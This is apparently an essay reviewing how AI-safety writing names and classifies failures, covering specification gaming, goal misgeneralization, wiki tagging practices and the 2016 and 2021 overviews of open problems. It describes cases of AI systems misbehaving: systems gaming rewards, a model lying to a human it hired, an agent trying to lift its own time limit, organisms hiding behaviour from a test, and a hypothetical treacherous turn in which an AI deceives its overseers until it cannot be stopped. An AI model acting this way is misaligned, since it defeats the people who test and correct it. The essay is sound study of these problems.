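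A list without strict categories makes such comparisons easy, but it also groups very different failures under one label. The 62 rows include a robot hand that fooled a human judge by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own, and a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents by playing moves so far away that they ran out of memory. These failures need different fixes, since better rewards would do little about the tic-tac-toe program and software security would do nothing about the boat. A newcomer could easily take the long list as evidence of one large problem with one solution.

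### A second list for goal misgeneralization

DeepMind researchers made a separate list for goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, October 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming and calls it a more subtle mechanism. The header of the copy of the specification gaming spreadsheet links to the goal misgeneralization list under "Related".

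Suppose the designers in the boat race example had rewarded the boat only for finishing, and trained it only on courses where the finish was to the right. If it then sailed skilfully to the right on a course that finished on the left, the case would belong on the second list, because the reward would have been correct throughout.

Dividing the examples by cause demands more of contributors, who need to know whether the training reward was right as well as what the system did. Anyone can find that out for the boat, but outsiders usually can't for a commercial language model. Some cases also fit neither list well. The mushroom networks were trained on correct labels, so their objective wasn't obviously wrong, but they had learned nothing about mushrooms and had no ability to carry over to a new situation.

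### The evolutionary collection and its sequel

Much like Krakovna, Lehman and colleagues had assembled their collection by asking people for stories. Theirs came from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software. The stories include the tall creatures that fell over and some digital organisms that learned to play dead. A researcher had been testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that reproduced faster than its parent, and the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over.

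Safety researchers took an interest in the 2018 paper. In their call for new stories, Dharna and colleagues describe it as a valuable resource for the safety community. As evidence, they cite three publications, one of them a review of the safety literature, and a Berkeley course that put the paper on its syllabus. Two of the call's five signatories, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, had co-written the 2018 paper, so they were partly praising their own work, but the credits in Krakovna's spreadsheet support their claim.

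*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel covering all of machine learning, appeared in August 2026. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes are newly documented, and the rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The earlier project made its contributors co-authors, which caused many difficulties, so the sequel instead credits contributors by name in the text.

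At least one of the 16 "newly documented" behaviours was already known. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, but it hid the details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. A 2017 paper had described this, and Krakovna's list already included it. In all, six of the 26 anecdotes also appear in the copy of her spreadsheet.

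The sequel can go into much more detail than a spreadsheet row. In one story, an agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded 40 percent of the time without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding it. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it was better at exploring.

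Dharna and colleagues also correct the well-known press story that GPT-4 hired a human on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Researchers had given the model an account on a site for hiring people and suggested that it hire someone, and a researcher did the clicking and typing. The model did make up the lie that it had a vision impairment.

A case only has to be surprising to qualify for the sequel, so the list admits successes that Krakovna's rule would exclude, such as Move 37 and a poker program whose enormous bets professionals later copied. It mostly leaves out tests that researchers stage to see whether a model will misbehave, such as simulated offices in which the model might resort to blackmail, and it would exclude *ImpossibleBench* for the same reason. The newest cases date from 2024, so the coding agents that now dominate discussion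 of reward hacking are largely missing. The closest case is the AI Scientist, an automated research system that ran into a two-hour limit on its experiments and tried to extend it to four hours instead of making its code faster.

Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, and use "reward hacking" for their heading even though Krakovna is a co-author. They divide it into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and call the boundary between the two fuzzy. For example, some agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II left the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers changed how the area's boundary worked, so the case is in the section on environments. If they had penalised the agents instead, it would have gone in the section on rewards. Goal misgeneralization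 appears as an example in the call for stories but isn't one of the paper's categories.

The sequel joins the two communities at least in its authorship, with Lehman and Clune from the evolutionary side and Krakovna from AI safety. Its contributors also show signs of a shared vocabulary. Mikayel Samvelyan describes a project that used an evolutionary algorithm to search for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers, but the search ended up fooling the model that scored the answers. Samvelyan calls that score the "fitness function" and the failure "reward hacking", whereas Lehman and colleagues had written of misspecified fitness functions eight years earlier.

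This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the call for stories asked for cases of "hacking a reward function", and contributors may have adopted the phrase. Researchers who now evolve programs with language models already belong to both fields, so citations from people who work in only one would be more informative. The paper is too recent to have many of those.

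## Forum wikis and glossaries

Krakovna's spreadsheet put cases from several fields under one name but did little to explain how that name related to the other terms. Wikis and glossaries are better for this, because each entry is about a term. People worried about AI risk were planning one several years before "reward hacking" became a common phrase.

### A plan for a scholarly wiki

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), posted a proposal on LessWrong called *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*. Muehlhauser thought that anyone who wanted to understand the subject clearly had to read several books and hundreds of articles and blog posts, work out the missing steps in their arguments, and talk to the leading experts for dozens of hours. Most of the research existed only in private documents and in the heads of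 people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Researchers in a large field can take citations from other people's reference lists, but the scholarly literature on AI risk was so small that each newcomer had to repeat the search for sources.

The wiki would resemble Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia that experts write and maintain. Only chosen authors could edit it, outside experts would comment on articles instead of formally reviewing them, and software would manage the references. Muehlhauser's list of about 110 possible articles included one on wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal, but none on Goodhart's law.

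The budget was $462,000, made up of about $48,000 for 1,920 hours of staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, and $30,000 for building and hosting the site. That is a little over $4,000 an article, about forty times what Thompson and Hanley later paid for each of their chemistry articles. The comparison is a bit unfair, since most of the wiki's articles were supposed to contain unpublished research. The staff figures are also inconsistent. Muehlhauser described the time as 80 hours a week for 24 months, which would be more than 8,000 hours, but 1,920 hours is 80 hours a month.

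One commenter objected that the internet is full of abandoned wikis, and asked why anyone would spend an hour revising an article once the initial effort ended. Another replied that the plan was to pay people. Muehlhauser agreed, and had no hope of relying entirely on volunteers. Paying people answers the objection only while the money lasts, and the budget covered two years. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, suggested other uses for the money, including adding the missing topics to the wiki LessWrong already had, with links to existing posts and papers.

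The institute did this first. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, a post from that November, credits eleven people with work on the new and expanded articles. It presents the work as preparation for the larger wiki, which the institute doesn't seem to have built. A reader posted a wish list of twelve more articles in the comments, and unpaid volunteers from the forum went on to write eight of them, including seven by Alex Mennen.

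### How LessWrong's tags handle synonyms

In 2020 LessWrong began to replace that wiki with a system that joins each encyclopedia page to a tag, a label that users attach to posts. Ruby, who works on the site, explains in *What's a Wikitag?* (2025) that if a page already describes a concept, it may as well list the posts about it too. Ruby and a group of volunteers moved more than 500 pages from the old wiki. The Alignment Forum shows pages from the same system.

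Ruby also wrote guidance for taggers, which LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page dates to 28 July 2020. It recommends giving a tag the name that most people would search for, such as "Emotions" instead of the more technical "Affect". Editors should put other likely search terms in the page's description, so that searches for those terms also find the page. They should also add a "See also" section linking to neighbouring concepts, because people often land on a related page first.

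A reader who searches for "specification gaming" can find a page titled "Reward hacking" if an editor has included the other name in the description. But that text doesn't stop someone from creating a second tag for the same thing. The programming site Stack Overflow had already tried a more formal system, in which each tag has its own list of synonyms. Its *Tag Folksonomy and Tag Synonyms* (2010) explains that users can maintain these lists without asking a moderator. On LessWrong, anyone who found duplicate tags had to message the staff, who at first had no tools for merging them.

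Users also vote on whether a tag fits a post. Each vote raises or lowers a relevance score, and votes from people with more karma, the site's measure of reputation, can count for more. The post keeps the tag as long as the score is above zero. By default, the tag's page lists the highest-scoring posts first, so newcomers start with those that voters thought most relevant. Staff can overrule the vote, for instance when they split a tag in two.

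### Drift, duplicates and references

Ruby warned that many people would apply tags without reading the descriptions, and that a tag could then drift from its intended meaning. *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, where users and staff argued about individual tags, contains an example. People had put "Biology" on anything that involved a living system, even if it would not have interested a biologist.

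The same thread has a longer argument about "Coalitional Instincts", a tag for the psychology of taking sides with one's group. Others wanted to call it "Tribalism", which everybody understands. The tag's defender replied that if people instantly understood the name in a slightly wrong way, they would skip the description and vote against posts that belonged there. A supporter of "Tribalism" guessed, from gut feeling, that the unfamiliar name cut the number of people who looked at the tag by a factor of two to five. The defender came to accept the change. LessWrong's August 2026 tag index lists 77 posts under "Tribalism" and no longer includes "Coalitional Instincts".

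"Reward hacking" and "Tribalism" are both easy to remember, and many people search for them, but someone who has never read a definition of either term can still feel sure of what it covers.

The 2026 index also shows that some of the early problems have been fixed and others remain. Bayes' theorem and Bayesianism once shared a tag, which one user thought conceptually awkward, and now have separate tags with 200 and 86 posts. But some duplicate tags remain. "Information theory" has 91 posts and "Information Theory" has 159, so a reader who opens the first may miss most of the site's posts on the topic. One renamed tag, "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')", includes the old name in its title.

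The system didn't support footnotes in 2020, though some pages now have them. An early restriction that matters more for split literatures was that users could tag forum posts but not outside links, so a page's automatic list left out any machine-learning paper that nobody had posted about. An editor could add the paper to the description by hand. If this restriction still holds, a tag can collect what forum members have written on a problem under several names, but an editor has to connect those posts with work by anyone else.

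### Entries on reward hacking

In May 2026 the Alignment Forum's entry on reward hacking consisted of one sentence and one link, to Goodhart's law, with no examples or papers. The sentence gave "specification gaming" as another name and described an AI, trained with reinforcement learning, that achieves the formal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its programmers intended.

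The boat fits this definition, but on a strict reading the program that deleted its target files doesn't, because an evolutionary algorithm produced it, not reinforcement learning. Krakovna's list still includes it as specification gaming. The entry treats two names as equivalent, which critics dispute, but adds a condition that excludes some of the best-known cases filed under one of them.

LessWrong's 2026 index has no tag for reward hacking or specification gaming. Ruby's explanation of wikitags suggests a possible reason. An editor can set a page to "wikiOnly", so that it displays no posts and users can't apply it to any. One reason to do so is that the page overlaps with an existing tag. The tag for Goodhart's law has 173 posts, so somebody may have decided that it was enough. Relevant posts could also be under "Reward Functions" (64), "Wireheading" (51) or "Outer Alignment" (410). The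 entry's single link takes readers to the Goodhart posts, but they would have to find the other tags themselves.

Wikipedia's article on reward hacking opens with almost the same sentence. One site probably copied the other, though it isn't clear which. The two pages otherwise have little in common. Wikipedia redirects "specification gaming" to this article, whose 31 references include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, DeepMind's post on specification gaming, the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and METR's post about recent models. A reader who knows only one of the names can therefore find the main sources for both, as well as the evolutionary literature.

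The article's oldest case is Eurisko, a program from around 1983 that invented rules of thumb and rated how useful they were. One of its rules, H59, earned the highest possible rating by taking credit for what other rules had accomplished. The programmers fixed this by moving part of the code to a section the rules couldn't modify. The article also includes evolved creatures that fell over and a program that deleted its target files. None of the three used reinforcement learning in the modern sense, so the article's examples are much broader than its opening definition. Most readers will probably learn the wider meaning from the examples, and a few may notice the mismatch.

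Wikipedia cites the 2022 formal treatment by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, but its title in the conference proceedings ends in "Reward Gaming". A search for one exact title could miss papers that cite it under the other.

A question-and-answer glossary for newcomers, in its entry *What is reward hacking?*, defines reward hacking as "a special case of specification gaming" in which the system is a reinforcement learning agent with a reward function as its objective. By this definition the deleted target files are specification gaming but not reward hacking, which agrees with Krakovna's list. The definition conflicts with the Alignment Forum's "also known as" and with the paper on evaluator stress tests, which made specification gaming one of six kinds of reward hacking. Someone who checked all three could conclude that reward hacking is the same as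 specification gaming, a part of it, or the larger category that contains it.

### Arbital and "context disaster"

Arbital was a website intended as a successor to Wikipedia. Its developers abandoned it in 2017, after Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words for it, mostly on topics related to alignment. Years later its pages loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register an account. In February 2025 LessWrong's staff worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. Arbital had become the kind of abandoned wiki the 2012 commenter had worried about, but its contents remained usable because other people hosted copies.

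The import brought in older names, such as Arbital's *Context disaster*, which describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak or confined and causes harm once it becomes smarter or has more freedom. In the running example, programmers want an AI to make people happy and train it to produce smiles. At first the AI can only get smiles by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it discovers tickling, and the programmers patch that. Once it understands people better, it considers giving them heroin, but it knows the programmers would respond by changing its goals, so it behaves in ways that reassure them until they can no longer stop it.

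The page divides such failures into three classes. In "more possibilities, more problems", the AI chooses from a wider range of options and its favourite is no longer one that people like. In a "treacherous turn", the AI knows that its goals differ from the programmers' and deliberately hides this until it is strong enough. "Revving into the red" covers the remaining cases, in which heavy optimisation pushes some part of the system into strange behaviour.

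Arbital also expresses the first two classes in symbols. Let V be the value of an outcome by human standards, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI, and let U be the AI's own measure of value. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected U it can find, first from a small set of options and later from a larger one. Call these choices π₁ and π₂, and let E[V | π] be the V an observer expects from policy π.

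- With more possibilities, E[V | π₁] is above 0 in the judgment of both the AI and its programmers, but E[V | π₂] is below 0. U has stayed the same throughout.
- In a treacherous turn, the programmers expect π₁ to give a V above 0, while the AI already expects it to end below 0.

The formulas compare what people want with what the AI wants, and they include no symbol for the reward that the designers used in training. They therefore apply equally whether the designers chose a bad reward or the AI learned the wrong goal from a good one. Arbital explicitly allows both possibilities in the smiling case, where the programmers may have asked for smiles on purpose or smiles may have been the rule that training reinforced.

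When LessWrong imported the material, its list of recommended pages glossed "context disaster" with the current term, "misgeneralization". This would help a reader of the list, but the word doesn't appear on the page itself. In November 2026 the Alignment Forum's *Context disaster* still had the old footnote in which Yudkowsky asked for "better terminology", and nobody had followed Ruby's 2020 advice to put other search terms in the description.

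### The names for goal misgeneralization

The gloss is also only roughly right, because the newer terms are narrower. In a 2019 preprint, Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew an influential distinction between outer and inner alignment. Training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser because it selects actions to achieve an objective of its own. Outer alignment means that the training objective captures what people intend, while inner alignment means that the model's objective matches the training objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between those two objectives.

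It is often hard to tell whether a neural network contains an optimiser. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and others wrote about "objective robustness failures", a term defined by what an agent does, with no claim about its internal workings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues renamed these failures "goal misgeneralization" in the 2022 version of the work, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper distinguishes them from capability failures, as when someone changes the contrast of the images an agent receives and it can no longer see well enough to play.

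Their main example of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The glossary's companion entry, *What is goal misgeneralization?*, explains that this happens because several possible reward functions can fit the training data equally well and differ only in new situations. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn exactly the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favours the first over the second.

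*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended its title term beyond reinforcement learning and made a correct specification central to it. Their post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes giving Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt with a few sample conversations about evaluating arithmetic expressions. In each sample, the model had to ask for the value of an unknown variable. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question before answering. It had learned its apparent goal from the examples in the prompt, without any reward.

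The smile-producing AI and the CoinRun agent show where the names differ in meaning. The table covers the case where the programmers rewarded smiles and the AI learned exactly that goal.

| Name | What it requires | AI rewarded for smiles | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context disaster | Good behaviour at first, then harm as the AI gains ability or freedom | Yes | No, its abilities didn't change |
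| Inner misalignment | A learned optimiser whose objective differs from the training objective | No, the two match | Only if the network is an optimiser |
| Objective robustness failure | Skilled pursuit of the wrong objective in new conditions | No, it still pursues what training rewarded | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions, despite a correct specification | No, the specification was wrong | Yes |

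"Objective robustness failure" and "goal misgeneralization" are close enough to treat as synonyms in most papers. "Context disaster" isn't a synonym of either, because some context disasters are cases of goal misgeneralization while others come from a badly chosen goal. A note on the page explaining this would be more useful than a one-word gloss, which obscures that the smile example is partly a case of bad specification.

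LessWrong's tags mostly follow the 2019 vocabulary. The August 2026 index lists 433 posts under "Inner Alignment" and 163 under "Mesa-Optimization", but has no tag for "goal misgeneralization", the term introduced in 2022. A machine-learning researcher who knew only that term would need to learn an older one before the tags were much use, even though some people who wrote the papers introducing the newer term also write on the forum.

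### Rival versions of a page

Another feature from Arbital is the "lens", a tab that holds a different version of a page. A defender of the idea argued that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. Rewriting a whole page takes much effort, and the previous author will often want the old text back. With lenses, a dissatisfied reader can write a complete alternative and leave the original alone. Readers "like" the versions they prefer, the site orders the tabs by likes, and a popular alternative can take the original's place.

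Commenters soon argued about the name "lens". One thought "version" would be clearer, while another said "lens" suggested the same text displayed differently. Arbital had also used lenses to explain one subject at several levels, so the word already covered more than rival opinions.

The arrangement looks promising for a disputed term. One version of the reward-hacking page could require that the system exploit its training reward, and another could include a coding agent that cheats on a task in its prompt. Both would be at the same address, so a search for either name could lead to both. But likes measure what forum members prefer, and a hurried reader may never open the second tab. Newcomers would then learn whichever definition forum members liked most, and researchers who don't use the forum would have no say in it.

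Lenses may also leave old terms in place. LessWrong's staff set a higher standard for changes to the best imported pages, particularly those in a single author's voice. This protects Yudkowsky's writing from careless edits, but it may discourage small corrections to the vocabulary, such as adding "misgeneralization" to the page on context disasters.

### Finding, wording and citation

There is some evidence, mostly anecdotal, that people use wikis to find things. In the 2020 thread about tags, one user felt "like a kid in a candy shop" among posts that had been inaccessible before. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, similarly combines tags with wiki pages. When a user there asked whether anybody used the wiki, only a few people replied. One liked having an overview of a topic together with a list of posts, but first had to ask whether the page behind a tag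 was the wiki. Another wanted to use it like Wikipedia but didn't trust it to summarise the posts under each tag.

Someone with a grant to work on that wiki was considering a more ambitious encyclopedia with articles commissioned from experts, close to what Muehlhauser had proposed in 2012. The tags might then need only a definition of one to three sentences and perhaps a short reading list. The Alignment Forum's entry on reward hacking is already that short but has no reading list, so a reader who learns the problem's second name from it still has to search again. Wikipedia's reader can go straight to the references.

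The entry's effect on wording is harder to judge. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes it as a sample of writing that largely assumes the training-based definition, so at least one critic considered it typical of how people use the term. The entry therefore records usage, but it may not have influenced it. Wikipedia has a nearly identical sentence, so a researcher who repeated the definition could have read it on either site. Thompson and Hanley's experiment gives some reason to expect a good encyclopedia article to change wording slightly, but they tested full articles on a much more popular site.

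Nobody seems to have shown that any of these entries changed what researchers cite. Authors normally cite the paper a wiki led them to and not the wiki itself, so even a successful entry would rarely appear in reference lists. The Alignment Forum's sentence could hardly have changed citations, since it names no papers. Muehlhauser's 2012 plan would have given researchers papers to cite for basic ideas. Editors would turn one to three wiki articles into a journal article, publish it, and then cite it on the wiki.

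## Overviews of open problems in machine-learning safety

Overviews that set out a field's open problems and propose research on them have given researchers the citable papers that Muehlhauser hoped a wiki would produce. The best known is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It restates several long-standing worries about AI as problems in ordinary machine learning.

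Many AI researchers at the time didn't want to discuss long-term risks. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, introduced a podcast about the paper by recalling that speakers at four White House symposia that summer often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is therefore about accidents, in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results.

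### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong. They illustrate each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no messes, so it switches off its vision.
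- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from writing down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with cases where designers could judge a system's work correctly, but it is impractical to do so often. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and the trouble comes from how the system learns.

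### From a forum post to an experiment

The discussion of side effects is an example of this translation. In a 2012 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact". Amodei and colleagues credit him with an informal version of the problem, but their reference list gives only the post's title and year, so most readers wouldn't know it came from a forum.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the problem of negative side effects in terms of reward. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage, so they need a general penalty for disturbing the environment.

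The simplest penalty is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. But this would make the robot resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still, so that it leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. Somebody still has to define "passive", though, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that keeps going.

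Another option is to penalise the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. Amodei and colleagues explain that this wouldn't quite work, because choosing whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

The proposed experiment is much simpler than the theory. Researchers would reward an agent for moving a block through a toy world full of vases, but the reward would not account for the vases. They would change the layout every time and see whether the agent learned to avoid the vases. The next year, Leike and colleagues included a related test in their gridworlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the task in that test as getting from one place to another without putting the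 environment in an irreversible state.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites both the 2016 overview and the gridworlds, and a second overview cited that paper in 2021. A researcher could follow this line of work without finding the LessWrong post. The 2016 overview therefore gave academic readers the idea but did little to lead them to the forum.

### Six sources of reward hacking

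Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, and list six ways in which it can arise.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The cleaning robot closes its eyes and sees no mess |
| Complicated systems | An agent could in principle run its own code from inside a Super Mario game |
| Abstract rewards | An agent finds inputs that fool the neural network judging its success |
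| Goodhart's law | Designers reward the robot for using cleaning supplies, and it pours bleach down the drain |
| Feedback loops | An algorithm shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them still more clicks |
| Environmental embedding | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

The six sources of reward hacking listed by Amodei and colleagues include Goodhart's law and environmental embedding, which later became known as wireheading. The categories overlap, and the paper says feedback loops can be considered a special case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, from later in 2016, would fit under Goodhart's law, because points had seemed a good measure of racing until the agent optimized for them. The program that deleted its target files is closer to environmental embedding. The 2016 term "reward hacking" therefore already covered both badly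 designed rewards and tampering, although later writers have often separated them.

The paper's 170 references are just as varied. They include Charles Goodhart on monetary policy, work on advertising systems, theoretical papers on wireheading, and two studies of evolved circuits. One of those studies describes the circuit that turned into a radio, an example that appeared in Krakovna's list two years later. The informal sources include Paul Christiano's essays on Medium and Jacob Steinhardt's blog, which Amodei and colleagues say partly inspired the paper. Christiano and Steinhardt were both co-authors, so some of the ideas reached the academic literature because the bloggers who had them wrote them up again.

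Amodei and colleagues also credit MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the heading "Futurist Community". They note that MIRI had worked on wireheading and some of the paper's other topics "at a more philosophical level". Machine-learning researchers could use these references to find the older work, though the heading probably didn't encourage many of them to read it.

### The 2021 overview

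Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new overview has twelve problems in four areas:

- **Robustness** is about withstanding hazards, including rare extreme events and deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring** is about identifying hazards. It covers anomaly detection, models that report their confidence and beliefs accurately, and hidden functions such as backdoors.
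- **Alignment** is about steering systems. Its problems are learning human values, turning them into action, proxy gaming, clarifying what the values should be, and unintended consequences.
- **Systemic safety** is about using machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, through better cyberdefence and better forecasts for decision-makers.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the areas depend on one another. Suppose that one neural network scores outcomes and another is optimized to get the highest score. Optimization will push the second towards inputs that the first misjudges, much as an attacker searches for an image that a classifier will mislabel. Work on adversarial robustness, already a large field in 2021, could therefore help with reward hacking. *Unsolved Problems* gave researchers in that field a new reason to care about the problem, but called it "proxy gaming". Its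 main text doesn't use "reward hacking", even though two of its four authors had helped write the paper that made the term well known.

Ideas from the alignment forums also appear under new names. The 210 references include no LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts, but they include the 2019 preprint that distinguished inner from outer alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce that problem with a maxim from a 1977 book on systems, "intrasystem goals come first". In notes for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that they expected systems theory to be more convincing to other readers.

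They also cite the same preprint under robustness, together with the 2021 work on objective robustness, when discussing "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. A forum user looking for inner alignment would have to find it in two areas, and that term appears in neither.

### The schemes side by side

| 2016 problem | Where it went in 2021 | Change |
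|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Alignment, as "unintended consequences" | New name and a wider meaning |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" | New name |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; parts under proxy gaming and monitoring | Broken up |
| Safe exploration | No heading | Dropped as a separate problem |
| Distributional shift | Robustness, with detection under monitoring | Split in two |

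"Robustness" is the only word from the 2016 headings that is also a heading in 2021, and its meaning changed. Amodei and colleagues considered a model trained on data from one distribution and used on data from another. They wanted it to do well on the new data most of the time and to detect when it was doing badly. In 2021, the first aim falls under robustness, and knowing when to distrust a model falls under monitoring.

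The 2021 scheme also counted more topics as safety. The 2016 paper listed security, misuse and transparency as related topics at the end. In the 2021 scheme, attacks on models made up half of the robustness category, and monitoring included detecting malicious users. Neither scheme included privacy or fairness, so neither overview did much to connect safety with AI ethics.

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted problems by what a defence does, whereas the 2016 categories were based on where the design went wrong, which explains much of the rearrangement. Anomaly detection, for example, can help with proxy gaming, cyberattacks and unfamiliar inputs, so it makes sense as a research area even though it doesn't correspond to any single cause of accidents. Hendrycks recalled that well-informed reviewers disagreed about parts of the alignment section, which some thought unimportant and others thought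 the most critical.

### Terms that spread and schemes that spread

Google Scholar listed about 5,000 works citing *Concrete Problems* by June 2026, according to josh l, a commenter on LessWrong. Even if the true figure were half that, the paper would be a major shared citation. The count doesn't show how many of those works used the five problems as a set. A count for the 2021 overview would have the same weakness, and that paper has had five fewer years to collect citations.

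In the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues tested four of the five problems from Amodei and colleagues' overview, but when defining them they cite the overview only for side effects. For the others they cite different works, such as a 2009 book on distributional shift and a 2014 review of safe exploration. The overview may have influenced their choice of problems more than these citations suggest.

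The prospect of funding may also have helped the paper spread. Karnofsky (2016), in the post *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy, a funder, would be most excited to support. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

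The terms "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are still in use, despite the 2021 decision to leave them out of the headings. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses "reward hacking" and cites the 2016 paper. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats scalable oversight as an active research agenda in machine-learning safety. Researchers can use either term without knowing that it was once part of a list of five problems.

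The 2016 scheme has lasted less well as a whole. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark and listed all five problems, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives the "classical AI safety framing" as specification, robustness, scalable oversight and safe exploration. Side effects and reward hacking have apparently merged into "specification", the word that Leike and colleagues used for such problems in 2017. The 2026 list still includes both headings that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped.

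Writers have also adopted the 2021 areas as a set, most clearly in broad works on policy and responsible AI. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists all four as key approaches to safety, but discusses alignment as a separate hard problem. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) divides AI safety into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "external safety", which it also calls systemic safety or AI security. Hendrycks's notes also use "External Safety", so this was probably an earlier name for the area. "AI security" fits the half of systemic safety that deals with cyberdefence, but not the half that deals with better decisions.

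"Alignment", "robustness" and "monitoring" were all in use before 2021, so a paper that contains one of them isn't evidence that the 2021 scheme spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, explains alignment, assurance and robustness, a set that matches neither overview. The 2021 scheme also didn't simply replace the 2016 one, so a newcomer now has to learn both to follow the literature. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes both, and observes that the 2016 problems concentrate on alignment and robustness while the 2021 scheme adds monitoring and systemic effects.

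### What the translation left out

Critics of these overviews can argue that translating the original concern into machine-learning terms left part of it out. Hendrycks's own notes support this. He writes that he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers, and only implied or hinted at risks to human survival. He then goes through the twelve problems and explains how each relates to those risks.

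A later EA Forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote shows how this affected the priorities. The 2021 paper mentions power-seeking briefly, as an example of an unintended goal. The post gives "power-averseness" its own heading and the highest rating for importance, because a misaligned system that gained enough power could permanently disempower humanity. MIRI's parallel machine-learning agenda from 2016 also addressed this concern. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk about that agenda, was organised around problems with "highly capable AI systems".

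Other critics think the overviews omit people and institutions. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. Under safe exploration they discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after test drives but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

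Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser that a Texas hospital built with IBM's Watson for $62 million. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal papers. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations.

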